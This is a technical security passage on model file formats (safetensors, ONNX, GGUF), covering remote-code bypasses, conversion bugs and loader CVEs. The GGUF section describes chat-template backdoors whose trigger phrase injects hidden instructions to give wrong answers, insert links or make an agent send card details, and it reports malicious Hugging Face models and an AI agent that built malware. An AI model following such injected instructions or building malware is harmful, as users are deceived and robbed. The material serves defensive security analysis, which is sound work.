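According to PyTorch's project page, "Loading a Safetensors file cannot run arbitrary code on your machine." The format is meant to work this way, but people usually load a whole repository rather than a single file. Hugging Face's libraries include the code for common architectures, but a developer with a new architecture can put Python files in the repository and specify in the configuration file which ones the library should run. Those files could do anything on the user's computer, so the library is supposed to refuse to run them unless the user turns on the `trust_remote_code` setting.

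In November 2026, an attacker targeted users who turn this setting on. The security company JFrog described the campaign in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises. An AI agent uploaded a fake version of the language model Llama 3.2, whose configuration file pointed to malicious Python code. If a user loaded the model with `trust_remote_code` on, the code would run before the library read any weights and send passwords and access keys to the attacker. The agent leaked its own keys when it tested the model on its own machine.

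The fake model also contained two malicious pickle files and a malicious chat template. PyTorch's default setting blocks the pickle files, and Hugging Face's Transformers library blocks the template, although some other software does not. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model that had Python code but no weights. Pickle scanners had nothing to detect in it, and Hugging Face showed no warning. A company that had banned pickle and accepted only safetensors weights could still have run this code.

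Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of real victims. Users could have protected themselves by leaving `trust_remote_code` off. Loading only models signed by known publishers would also have worked, if the signature covered the configuration and Python files as well as the weights.

The setting itself has had flaws. CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes one in its notice *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (1 September 2026). The flaw affects versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 of Transformers. When a model comes with its own code for generating text, the library saves that code to the user's disk before asking for permission to run it. It doesn't run the code without permission, but the file stays on the disk even if the user refuses. CERT/CC warns that the library might run it later,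 while loading a model that the user does trust. There was no official fix when CERT/CC published the notice.

The flaws that Zaban and Shani reported in July 2026 were more serious, because they let a model run code without any permission. They affected diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio, which has about seven million downloads a month. The library checked for custom code when downloading a model, but did not repeat the check when it looked for the code again during loading. An attacker could get around the setting by making the loading step find code that the download check had missed.

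One way to get code to run was to name its file `None.py`. If the user had not asked for any custom code, the loading step turned the missing name into the word "None" and looked for `None.py`. The download step did not convert the name, so the code ran without any warning. The code could return a working model, so the user might notice nothing wrong. The flaw is rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

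Another flaw depended on timing. The library downloaded and checked the configuration, then downloaded the rest of the repository in a separate request. An attacker who changed the configuration between the two requests could get malicious code past the check. The gap was only about 0.3 seconds, but someone who controlled a popular model could make and reverse the change many times a day, affecting a few users each time. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026) rates this flaw 7.5 because it is harder to exploit. Another researcher found three more ways around the setting, two of which affected models already saved on the user's computer.

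Zaban and Shani had reported the first two flaws in March, and Hugging Face fixed all the flaws in diffusers 0.38.0. Zaban and Shani date the release to 30 April, but *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) gives 1 May. Zaban and Shani also found a related problem in Transformers. After a user had read a model's code and agreed to run it, some parts of the library could download a newer version of the code. The library prints a warning but runs the new code anyway.

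Users can prevent this kind of switch by telling the library to download one exact version of the repository. A signed list of hashes of all the files would reveal the change and show who had approved the originals. Neither measure would help if the approved version already contained a malicious `None.py`, so users of diffusers still need the updated library.

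## ONNX: carrying the computation between frameworks

Unlike a safetensors file, an ONNX file holds the steps of a model's computation as well as its weights, so a program can run the model without its original Python code. Microsoft and Facebook introduced the format in 2017, and the Linux Foundation now hosts the project. One program translates the model into a graph of these steps and another runs the graph, and either can make mistakes. ONNX also has no built-in signature, and the loaders examined so far ignore the one field that could reveal altered weights.

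### What the file stores

ONNX relies on Protocol Buffers, a system from Google for turning structured data into bytes. Developers write a schema that gives each field a number and a type, and the file refers to the fields by number. Field 1 of an ONNX model, for example, is the version of the format, and the bytes 08 0E mean that field 1 holds the integer 14. This takes less space than JSON, which spells out every field's name, but a program needs the schema to interpret the file.

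In the ONNX specification, the main part of a model is its graph, which contains a list of nodes. Each node names an operator, such as addition, along with its inputs and outputs. If one node has an output named "x" and another has an input named "x", the first node's result passes to the second. The weights are named tensors in the same graph. The nodes must be listed in an order that a program can run from top to bottom, so branches and loops need special operators that contain smaller graphs.

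The specification also requires the graph to be free of side effects, meaning it only computes outputs from inputs. Unlike a pickle file, it has no instruction for calling any function on the user's computer.

The file names each operator, and separate documents define what the operators do. ONNX groups the operators into numbered operator sets. ONNX's *API Reference* lists operator set 28 and format version 14 for release 1.23.0. The operator set's number goes up whenever the developers add, remove or change an operator. Each model file records which set it uses, so software that supports several versions can apply the right one.

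### One layer from PyTorch to another program

The documentation for PyTorch's ONNX exporter, *torch.onnx* (2025), includes a small model with one convolution layer. A convolution slides small grids of weights across an image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. This layer has 128 grids of 5×5 weights. Each grid also has one extra number that is added to its results, which brings the total to 3,328 weights. The input is a single-channel 128×128 image. A 5×5 grid fits at 124 positions in each direction, so the output is 128 arrays of 124×124 numbers. The model then replaces negative results with zero.

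In PyTorch, this computation is one line of a Python class: `return torch.relu(self.conv1(x))`. To export it, the developer gives the exporter the model and an example input. The exporter records the operations on tensors and leaves out the surrounding Python. It then replaces each PyTorch operation with ONNX operators, simplifies the graph and writes the file. In simplified form, the result has two nodes:

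`conv_out = Conv(input, conv1.weight, conv1.bias)`
`output = Relu(conv_out)`

The `Conv` node also has settings for the size of the grid, how far the grid moves at each step and how to handle the image's edges. ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's program for running ONNX models, can read this file, find its own routines for `Conv` and `Relu`, and run them with the stored weights. It doesn't need PyTorch or the original class.

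The exported model is less flexible than the original. The exporter records the shape of the example input, so this file accepts only one 128×128 image at a time unless the developer marks some dimensions as variable. Any non-tensor argument becomes a fixed part of the model. The exporter also removes ordinary Python loops and conditions, with a few exceptions, so a developer whose model chooses between two paths may have to rewrite that choice.

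Some operations have no single equivalent in ONNX. *Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of PyTorch's `torch.max`, which finds the largest number in each row and its position. For the row 3, 9, 4 it returns 9 and position 1, counting from 0. The ONNX version needs two operators, `ReduceMax` for the value and `ArgMax` for the position. A converter needs a translation like this for every operation it supports.

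### What the Purdue study found

Jajal and colleagues were the first to systematically study how these converters fail. They surveyed 92 engineers who use Hugging Face, of whom 39 used ONNX. Of the 54 who answered a question about problems with ONNX, 32 (59%) had run into them. The most common problems were crashes and differences in performance between the original and converted models, each affecting 19 of the 32.

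The researchers then read 200 resolved bug reports, half from PyTorch's converter and half from TensorFlow's. In 148 of them (74%), the fault was in the step that replaces the framework's operations with ONNX operators. The converter crashed in 112 cases (56%). In another 65 (33%), it produced a valid ONNX file that computed the wrong thing.

These percentages come from 2023 data on bugs that people reported and developers fixed, so they do not give the chance that a conversion will fail. Wrong models may be more common than the figures suggest, because users notice a crash immediately but have to compare outputs to find a wrong model.

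To estimate how often conversion fails, the researchers took 1,761 real models from Hugging Face and tried to convert each one from both frameworks, making 3,522 attempts. Hugging Face's preparation software failed in 798 of these attempts. Of the 2,724 attempts that reached a converter, 2,573 (94%) produced a model that loaded in ONNX Runtime and matched the original. Only 20 produced a model with different outputs.

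Jajal and colleagues conclude that real models convert well. That is a fair description of the converters alone, but someone using the whole chain of tools would have obtained a working model only 73% of the time. Some of the 20 mismatches may have been harmless, because the researchers counted any difference of at least 10⁻⁷, which is slightly smaller than the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 1.

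Artificial models did much worse. The researchers generated 3,544 random models from operators that ONNX supports, and only 924 (26%) converted, loaded and gave the right outputs. Another 320 ran but gave different outputs. No single operator explained these errors, since the correct models used nearly all the same operators. But 312 of the 320 contained a sequence of operators that never appeared in a correct model, and few of the sequences in the faulty models appeared in the converters' own tests. Testing operators one at a time would therefore miss many of these errors.

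The researchers had also expected large updates to the operator set to cause more bugs. They found only a weak correlation (0.34) between the size of an update and the number of bug reports that followed it.

### Newer exporters and tests

PyTorch has since replaced the exporter that the Purdue researchers studied. The new one, the default since version 2.9, records the model's operations differently and uses a newer set of translation rules. It can also run the converted model in ONNX Runtime and compare the results with the original's. This check is off by default, so a developer who does not know about it could still publish an incorrectly converted model.

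Recent tests suggest that conversion is now reliable for well-known models at full precision. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and one sentence-sentiment classifier for ONNX Runtime and three other systems for running models. All 34 conversions that strictly kept 32-bit numbers gave the same top answer as PyTorch on every one of the 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences tested. However, the five models are popular, so converter developers have probably tested them.

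Less standard models can still be difficult to convert. *AIPC* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to move PyTorch projects onto other devices, lists variable input shapes, control flow, complex indexing and non-standard operators as possible causes of failure. The paper covers device conversion in general, but PyTorch's exporter has to handle the same features.

A correct ONNX file can also give wrong results if the program that reads it has an error. *Tensor-Algebraic Property Skeletons* (2026) describes AI agents that write tests for compilers, which turn a graph into code for a particular processor. One test found an error in ONNX-MLIR's version of `SpaceToDepth`, an operator that rearranges blocks of pixels. Suppose an image has a red channel with the values a, b, c, d and a green channel with the values e, f, g, h. For a 2×2 block, the standard requires the order a, e, b, f, c, g, d,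 h, but ONNX-MLIR returned a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h.

Every number was correct, so nothing crashed, but the next layer would have received the numbers in the wrong places. The two orders are the same for a single-channel image, so a test with one would have missed the error.

### Custom operators and version gaps

Developers can add custom operators when the standard ones are not enough. A survey respondent in the Purdue study, for example, complained that ONNX did not support Fourier layers. The file stores a custom operator's name and settings but not its code, much as a pickle file stores the names of classes but not their code. The developer can include a fallback built from standard operators, which lets other software run the model, perhaps more slowly. Without a fallback, the recipient has to install separate code for the operator, and a signature on the ONNX file would not cover that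 code.

Programs can lack standard operators too. ONNX's *backend scoreboard* lists how different programs perform on the project's operator tests. On 4 May 2026, ONNX Runtime 1.25.1 supported 187 of 201 operators and passed 85% of the tests. Another program, tract, supported 109 operators and passed 33%. These scores do not measure what share of real models would work, because a program can run any model whose operators it supports.

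Support for a new operator set can also be partial. The change that added operator set 23 to ONNX Runtime left out the set's three new operators, `Attention`, `RMSNormalization` and `RotaryEmbedding`, which are common steps in language models. GeneSys, another compiler in *Tensor-Algebraic Property Skeletons*, could not import old models, those with an operator set below 7, because it did not check whether an earlier step had returned a result. PyTorch advises developers to choose an operator set that the recipient's software supports, and ONNX has a tool for converting models between versions.

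The ONNX standard has been unclear in places. Release 1.21 settled how to divide integers, resolving what the project's parent foundation, LF AI & Data, calls a long-standing ambiguity. Dividing −7 by 2 gives −3.5, which one program might cut to −3 and another might round down to −4. ONNX now requires programs to drop the fraction, so the answer is −3. Release 1.22 corrected the order of two steps in the `Attention` operator, according to its release notes. These cases matter for signing because two people can use a signature to prove they have the same file, yet their software can still compute different results from it.

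Stricter rules can make existing files invalid. A test version of ONNX 1.22 began rejecting convolutions whose input had fewer than three dimensions. One test model in ONNX Runtime broke this rule, and ONNX Runtime's developers had to correct it.

### Numerical differences after quantisation

Full-precision models usually give the same answers after conversion, but quantisation can change the answers. A common form of quantisation stores numbers as 8-bit integers. The converter chooses a scale, divides each number by it and rounds the result. With a scale of 0.02, for example, 0.513 becomes 25.65, which rounds to 26 and stands for 0.52. The converter chooses scales for the values passed between layers by running the model on sample inputs, which is called calibration.

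Rane found that this can change many answers with almost no effect on accuracy. ONNX Runtime's 8-bit version of ResNet-50, an image classifier, gave a different answer from the original on about 320 of 7,854 images (4.07%). It corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points. In the other 104 or so cases, both answers were wrong.

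The choice of calibration images had nearly as large an effect. Two 8-bit versions made with the same ONNX Runtime settings but different calibration images disagreed on 3.44% of answers. A label such as "8-bit ResNet-50" is therefore not enough to identify a model, and neither is a record of the converter and its settings that omits the calibration images.

An ordinary accuracy test would catch more serious damage. ONNX Runtime's 8-bit version of EfficientNet, another image classifier, lost almost 60 percentage points of accuracy. To find the subtler changes, Rane suggests comparing the original and converted models' answers on the 200 inputs where the original is least certain. For the image models, this test caught all 40 conversions that changed at least 0.5% of answers, while a test with 200 random inputs caught 38.

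Even the same quantised file can give different answers on different machines. *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026) compared pairs of systems running one 8-bit ONNX file. Their answers matched on all 1,000 inputs when both systems used the same integer arithmetic routine, but on only 958 to 965 when the routines differed. The full-precision version gave identical answers on every system tested. The mismatches came from how each routine rounds and adds numbers, so checking the file's hash or signature could not have revealed them.

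### Large models and the 2 GB limit

An ONNX file cannot be larger than 2 GB, because Protocol Buffers limits messages to that size. That is enough for roughly 500 million weights at four bytes each. A language model with seven billion weights takes about 14 GB even at two bytes each. Larger models therefore keep their weights in one or more external data files, and PyTorch's exporter now does this by default for models of any size.

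ONNX's *External Data* explains how the graph refers to these files. Each tensor has a location, which is the path to the file, plus an optional starting position and length. For the convolution layer, the entries might be:

| Tensor | Location | Offset | Length in bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| `conv1.weight` | `my_model.onnx.data` | 0 | 12,800 |
| `conv1.bias` | `my_model.onnx.data` | 16,384 | 512 |

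The gap between the tensors exists because ONNX recommends starting each tensor at a multiple of the computer's memory page size, usually 4,096 bytes, so that the operating system can map the file straight into memory. But the 3,584 bytes in the gap could contain anything, since ONNX's loader checks only that each tensor lies within the file. The safetensors loader would reject a file with such a gap.

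External data makes it possible to distribute large language models in ONNX, but there appears to be no published count of how many people do so. The project is adding support for these models. In August 2025, release 1.19 changed the `Attention` operator so that a model can update its stored results for earlier tokens in place instead of copying them (ONNX, 2025). Release 1.22 added operators for newer kinds of language model.

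These additions show that developers want to run language models in ONNX, but they are weak evidence of how many models people share in the format. Well-known language models such as Llama 4 come as safetensors, so an ONNX copy would usually be a conversion, and its user would have to trust the converter too.

### The checksum that loaders ignore

An external data entry can also include a checksum of the whole data file, computed with SHA-1, an older hash function than SHA-256. A loader could use the checksum to detect a data file that does not match the graph.

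According to its source code, ONNX's own loader reads and stores the checksum but never calculates the data file's hash to compare the two. The project's list of protections, *External Data Security*, covers the file's path and size but not its hash.

Other programs also seem to ignore the checksum. ONNX Runtime's documentation describes an object for external weights that stores only the file's path, the starting position and the size. The loader in rten, another program for running ONNX models, has a record with the same three items. Either program could still verify the checksum elsewhere, but a test of ONNX Runtime also suggests that it doesn't.

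The test, *ONNX external_data checksum gap*, used a model with a single weight. The graph file contained the hash of a data file with the value 1, but the actual data file contained 999. ONNX 1.21.0's checker accepted the model, even with all its checks on. ONNX Runtime 1.23.2 then ran it and returned 999 without a warning. The tester had used SHA-256 instead of SHA-1, which the specification calls for. A program that compared SHA-1 hashes would still have found a mismatch, unless it skipped checksums of the wrong length.

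The field therefore gives users no protection in ONNX's own library, and probably none in ONNX Runtime. To check the weights, users have to hash the data file with a separate tool.

### Links to files outside the model

External data caused other security problems in 2026, because a model can specify which file the loader reads. ONNX does not allow paths that lead outside the model's folder, but an attacker could get around this with a symbolic link, a small file that points to another file. If the model's data file was a link to the user's private key, the loader would follow it and read the key as if it were weights.

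OSV's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026) describes this flaw, and *CVE-2026-34446* (2026) describes a similar one with hard links. A hard link is a second name for an existing file. It looks like an ordinary file, so ONNX's check for symbolic links missed it. OSV published both entries on 1 April 2026 and rates them medium severity, at 5.5 and 4.7 out of 10. Both flaws let an attacker read files but not change them. ONNX 1.21.0 fixed both flaws.

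ONNX now resolves a file's path before opening it and refuses symbolic links. It also rejects any file with more than one hard link, so a harmless data file with a second link will fail to load too.

The project fixed a related problem with the length field. An attacker could set a tensor's length to several petabytes, and the loader would try to reserve that much memory even if the data file was tiny. The loader now compares the length with the file's actual size. Signatures could have kept out models from strangers, but only these checks protect users when a trusted publisher signs a malicious file by mistake.

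### The hash that came from the attacker

A more serious flaw affected `onnx.hub`, a feature for downloading models from GitHub repositories. When a user chose an unofficial repository, ONNX displayed a warning and asked whether to continue. But if a program turned on the `silent` setting, ONNX skipped both. NVD received the report, CVE-2026-28500, on 17 March 2026 and lists versions up to 1.20.1 as affected. According to NVD, an attacker could combine this flaw with others that allow files to be read, and steal passwords as soon as the model loads.

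ONNX checked the SHA-256 hash of each model it downloaded against a manifest, a list of the models and their expected hashes. But the manifest came from the same repository as the model, according to the project's advisory in Corgea's *ONNX Untrusted Model Repository Warnings Suppressed by silent=True in onnx.hub.load()*. An attacker who controlled the repository could replace the model and put the new hash in the manifest, and the check would still pass. The advisory rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10. The developers resolved it by removing the feature.

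SHA-256 worked correctly throughout. The hash showed that the model matched the manifest, which helps detect a damaged download, but it didn't show that either file came from someone the user trusted. The expected hash can stop an attacker only if it comes from a source the attacker cannot change. It could be one the user saved after checking an earlier copy, or one in a manifest signed by a developer whose public key the user already has.

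The checksum for external data would have the same weakness even if loaders compared it. It is stored in the graph file, which usually comes from the same place as the weights, so an attacker could replace both. If the developer also signed the graph file, the signature would protect the checksum and the checksum would protect the weights, so one signature could cover both files.

That arrangement would need a stronger hash than SHA-1 and loaders that reject a mismatch. In 2017, researchers created two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A dishonest developer could have one such data file inspected and its hash signed, then distribute the other.

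### What the assurance case promises

The ONNX project describes its protections in a Security Assurance Case, which supports its application for a badge from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). ONNX (2026) dated the draft February 2026, and the version from ONNX (2026) dated August describes several of the protections differently:

| Subject | February draft | August version |
|---|---|---|
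| Validation when a model loads | On by default, for every model | Not automatic, so the user must run the checker |
| Fields that the schema does not define | Rejected | Accepted and kept |
| Encryption of models | "Not provided"; users must arrange it | Not mentioned |
| Automated testing with malformed input | Not yet | At an early stage |

The August version probably corrects the document rather than describing a change in the software, since neither the 1.21 nor the 1.22 release notes mention turning validation off. Anyone who relied on the February draft may have believed that ONNX checked every model, when they needed to run the checker themselves. The August version also includes a warning that a model can pass the checker and still contain nodes that break the specification.

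Keeping unknown fields helps older software read newer files. It would also let the project add a signature field without breaking that software. But an older loader would ignore the signature and open the model even if someone had altered it. Users would also need to know in advance that a model should be signed, because otherwise an attacker could remove the signature without their noticing.

The August version drops the draft's whole list of limitations, including the statement about encryption. There is no sign that the project has added encryption since February. A company that wants to keep its weights secret still has to encrypt the files with another tool.

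### Signed software but unsigned models

The ONNX project signs its own software. According to ONNX, its packages come with attestations from Sigstore, a service that records signatures in a public log. Users can check that the project's build system made the package and that nobody has changed it since. This protects them from a fake copy of the ONNX library, but it doesn't verify the models they open with it.

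ONNX does not define a way to sign models. Its specification lists eleven fields for a model, including its graph, the operator sets it needs and the name of the tool that created it, but none for a signature or public key. The free-form metadata could hold a signature but, as with safetensors, other software would have no standard way to check it.

A signature inside the file would also need rules about which bytes it covers. Protocol Buffers does not guarantee that two programs will write the same data as the same bytes. If a user opened a model and saved it again without changing anything, the signature could fail. A detached signature has the same problem but works as long as nobody saves the file again. OpenSSF's Model Signing tool uses detached signatures and, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), supports models in any format.

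### Using safetensors for an ONNX model's weights

An ONNX graph can use weights stored in a safetensors file. The tool ONNX Safetensors creates ONNX files that do this, and ONNX Runtime can run them. This works because safetensors stores each tensor as an unbroken run of bytes after its header, and ONNX needs only the offset (starting position) and length of those bytes. For example, an ONNX graph could use the tensor named "test" in the earlier 88-byte safetensors file with an offset of 72 and a length of 16 bytes.

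One copy of the weights can then serve both PyTorch and ONNX users. If the tool doesn't change the weights, the safetensors file can keep its original hash and its developer's signature. Whoever creates the graph would sign only the new ONNX file. Users would still have to trust that graph, because it determines what the software does with the weights.

ONNX software can read these tensors without parsing the safetensors header, so it may skip the checks that the safetensors loader makes. A careful user could open the file with the safetensors library before running the ONNX model.

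The tool can also put the graph and weights together in one safetensors file, which a developer could cover with a single hash. ONNX Runtime cannot run this combined file, so the recipient first has to extract the graph into a separate ONNX file. A signature on the combined file would not cover the extracted one, so the recipient would have to check the signature before extracting the graph.

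## GGUF: one file for running language models locally

GGUF is the usual format for people who run language models on their own computers. One file can hold the weights, tokenizer, chat template and settings, so a user can download it and start chatting. The single file is also easy to sign, because one hash covers all these parts. But the company that trains a model often leaves volunteers to convert it to GGUF, and anyone who makes or republishes a GGUF file can change how the model behaves without retraining it. In November 2026, a security researcher reported that attackers were doing this on Hugging Face.

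### The layout of a file

ggml's specification divides the file into five parts. The header contains the letters "GGUF", a version number, and the number of tensors and metadata entries. The metadata is a list of named values, such as the architecture, the vocabulary and the chat template. Next comes a table with each tensor's name, shape, number type and position, then some padding, and finally the weights.

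The 2×2 tensor from the safetensors example would look like this in a GGUF file with one metadata entry:

| Position | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | The letters "GGUF" |
| 4–7 | Format version, 3 |
| 8–15 | Number of tensors, 1 |
| 16–23 | Number of metadata entries, 1 |
| 24–68 | The entry `general.architecture`, with the value "llama" |
| 69–112 | The tensor's name, shape, number type and offset |
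| 113–127 | Fifteen zero bytes of padding |
| 128–143 | The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 |

llama.cpp could not run this model because it lacks metadata that a real Llama model needs, such as the number of layers. The padding is needed because the weights must start at a multiple of 32 bytes, unless the metadata sets a different alignment. The tensor's offset is 0, counted from the start of the weights, so a loader reads its 16 bytes from position 128 up to position 144.

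GGUF has the fixed opening bytes and version number that Trail of Bits recommended for safetensors. It has no standard field for a signature and no rule that the file must end where the last tensor does.

### Why llama.cpp needed its own format

Formats before GGUF stored a model's settings as a list of unnamed values. Programs could not reliably tell which architecture a file contained, and adding a setting broke compatibility with existing models. GGUF names every setting, so developers can add new ones without breaking compatibility.

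The developers also considered existing formats. According to ggml, these needed extra software libraries, had little or no support for 4-bit weights, or had no place for a vocabulary. The developers also wanted control over the format's future.

Other programs for running models locally, such as Ollama and LM Studio, read GGUF. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had over 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026, across about 180,000 repositories. The format accounts for about 89.5% of the quantised models there. The hub's GGUF files contain 3,130 different chat templates, few enough that a small team could read them all.

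### Quantisation changes the bytes

Most GGUF files hold quantised weights. The most common methods are the "k-quants", which store each weight in roughly two to six bits. A 4-bit method replaces each weight with a whole number from 0 to 15, and a group of weights shares a scale and a minimum:

weight ≈ whole number × scale + minimum

Suppose the scale is 0.1 and the minimum is −0.8. For a weight of 0.13, the converter calculates (0.13 + 0.8) ÷ 0.1 = 9.3 and stores 9. When the program runs the model, it calculates 9 × 0.1 − 0.8 = 0.1. The weight has changed by 0.03 and takes up half a byte instead of two or four. Seven billion weights then need about 3.5 GB, plus some space for the scales and minimums, compared with 14 GB at two bytes each.

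*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes the k-quant method in detail. The converter handles 256 weights at a time, which the 4-bit version splits into eight groups of 32. For each group, the converter tries several scales and keeps the scale and minimum that give the smallest overall error. It then also rounds the scales and minimums to save more space. In a label such as Q4_K_M, the 4 is the number of bits and the M shows roughly how many layers the converter kept at higher precision.

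Conversion to GGUF can affect the weights even without quantisation. For some architectures, the converter rearranges the weights to make the model run faster. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026), a comparison of five ways to run the same models, warns that exporting 16-bit weights to 16-bit GGUF may introduce small numerical differences. As with any conversion, the original developer's signature no longer applies, so any signature on the GGUF file must come from whoever converted it.

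### Chat templates with hidden instructions

A chat template is a program written in the Jinja2 language that runs every time the user sends a message. In 2024, a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a Python version of llama.cpp, let a malicious template run code on the user's computer. The developers fixed it by restricting what templates can do. Fogel and colleagues, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, showed that an attacker can still do a lot of harm within those restrictions.

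In their attack, someone downloads a GGUF model, adds fewer than ten lines to its template and publishes the new file. The extra lines check the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase is there, the template adds a hidden instruction to the part of the text that the model treats as most authoritative. Otherwise the template produces exactly the same text as the original, so someone who tries the model without the phrase will notice no difference.

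The researchers tested 18 models with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. In one test, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction told the model to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. In the other tests, it told the model to include a link of the attacker's choice:

| Average across the models | Original template | Altered template and trigger |
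|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 89.6% | 14.8% |
| Answers with a visible link | 0% | 90% |
| Answers with a link hidden in an HTML comment | 0% | 81% |
| Answers with an encoded link | 0% | 67% |

The wrong answers were fluent and confident. One model gave Sydney as the capital of Australia and 1881, instead of 1884, as the year Nikola Tesla moved to the United States. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed close to normal even with the altered template.

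The effect varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-70B got 0.2% of the questions right after the trigger, while Qwen3-4B got 67.6%. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better are also easier to attack this way, though they don't claim to have shown that one causes the other.

According to the abstract, the results hold across 18 models and four inference engines (programs that run models), but the comparison between engines used only three of the models. Their results differed by less than 5% on average between llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, which is plausible because all four apply the template before the model receives any text. The abstract's figure of more than 80% for links also excludes encoded links.

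The attack is more dangerous when the model controls an agent, a program that can act for the user. The researchers asked a shopping agent to buy two items from a mock shop using fake card details. The appearance of a checkout form triggered the attack. In all four trials, the agent sent the card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase as usual.

In AgentDojo, a larger set of agent tests, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with Mistral-8B, 69% with GPT-OSS-20B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the success rate was at most 0.8%. A defence in AgentDojo that marks off text from outside sources, such as emails, made no measurable difference because the malicious instruction came from the template.

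Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face, and its scanners raised no warnings. The company had already replied to their report in June 2025 that it did not consider the problem a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for checking the models they download.

Users can defend themselves by comparing the template in a GGUF file with the one the original developer published. The researchers released a tool for this, but it will also flag many harmless changes, because companies often add their own instructions to templates. Scanners could look for suspicious patterns instead, but an attacker could disguise the trigger.

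A signature would expose this attack if someone altered a file after a trusted converter signed it, but not if the attacker signed the file themselves and published it from their own account.

### Malware in five Hugging Face models

On 26 November 2026, the security research group Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that five contained malicious GGUF models, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day. The attackers advertised all five as "uncensored" or similar versions of language models, meaning versions modified not to refuse requests.

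The "victims" in the title are downloads, and one person may have downloaded a model several times. Loading a model did not by itself infect anyone's computer. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that the number of infected computers is unknown.

Two of the models, with 1,946 of the downloads, came from an account called Mir2k. Each had a Windows program attached after the last tensor. The program could steal passwords, record keystrokes and use the computer to mine cryptocurrency. Mir2k uploaded the models on 22 and 24 November with normal chat templates, then replaced the templates on 26 November. The new templates contained an instruction to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, a command language for Windows. If a user ran that line, it extracted the program from the model file and started it.

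People who downloaded the models before 26 November have the hidden program but not the template that activates it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that the account also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected soon.

The other three models came from an account called timdedid, and their files were identical. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added an instruction for an agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Fogel and colleagues had tested the same method. It could work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Malspark could not obtain the script, so nobody knows what it did.

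Loaders did not detect the hidden program because they read only the parts of the file that the header and tensor table point to. An attacker could append a program of any size to the 144-byte example file, starting at position 144, and the model would load and behave as before. Loaders also accepted the altered templates because they used only ordinary Jinja2 features.

Virus scanners could also miss the programs. In one of the two Mir2k models, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that checked only the last few kilobytes would have missed it. In the other, the attacker had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that scanners look for. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes a virus scan of every file at each update. But many language models are over 2 GB, which according to Cornelißen is the limit that Hugging Face's documentation gives for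 these scans.

Other evidence partly confirms the report. Cornelißen found on 29 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. A copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama's own collection, with 173 downloads, and its SHA-256 hash matched the one Malspark had published. This confirms that the file exists, but the account of what the malware does comes only from Malspark. Hugging Face does not appear to have commented publicly. The Taiwanese national newspaper 自由時報 also covered the story in *本地AI模型暗藏木馬！Hugging Face驚見5個惡意GGUF模型、下載逾2400次* (2026), which attributes the findings to Malspark.

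Signatures alone would not have stopped either attacker. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes an option to sign uploads, and both attackers controlled their own accounts, so they could have signed every version of their files, including the ones with new templates. A user who had saved the hash of a Mir2k model on 24 November would have noticed the later change, but their copy already contained the hidden program.

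A rule to load only models signed by known publishers would have blocked all five. It would also have blocked most harmless uncensored models, because the original developer rarely makes them and would have no reason to sign them. People who want these models have to decide whose modified versions to trust.

Some defences work without signatures. A GGUF loader could refuse files with leftover bytes, as the safetensors loader does. This would have blocked the Mir2k files, though Düzgün found two other places in a GGUF file where data can be hidden. Users can also set llama.cpp to ignore the template in the file and use one they have checked, which would have bypassed the hidden instructions in all five models. Malspark's tool, gguf-radar, removes hidden data and writes a clean file with the same weights, but the new file would need a new signature.

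### Flaws in llama.cpp's loader

The Mir2k attack needed the user to run a command, but a malicious file could exploit flaws in the loader as soon as someone opens it. llama.cpp uses counts and sizes from the file to calculate how much memory to reserve. If a calculation overflows, the program may reserve too little and then write the file's contents over other data in memory.

NVD's *CVE-2025-53630 Detail* describes an overflow of this kind in the function that opens GGUF files. The developers fixed it but missed some related code. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail*, an attacker could get around the fix and write at least 528 bytes of their own data past the end of the reserved memory.

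Another overflow affected the calculation of a tensor's size. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes a tensor whose stated shape would need exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of memory, but whose size llama.cpp calculated as 4 MB. An attacker might have been able to use this to run code. The developers have fixed this flaw too.

On 15 May 2026, Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) listed several flaws in llama.cpp's GGUF loader and in its Python reader for the format. It rated one of them, a missing upper limit on the alignment value, as critical. Underhill's *DEF CON 34* (2026) reports that researchers presented ten memory flaws in llama.cpp at the DEF CON security conference in August.

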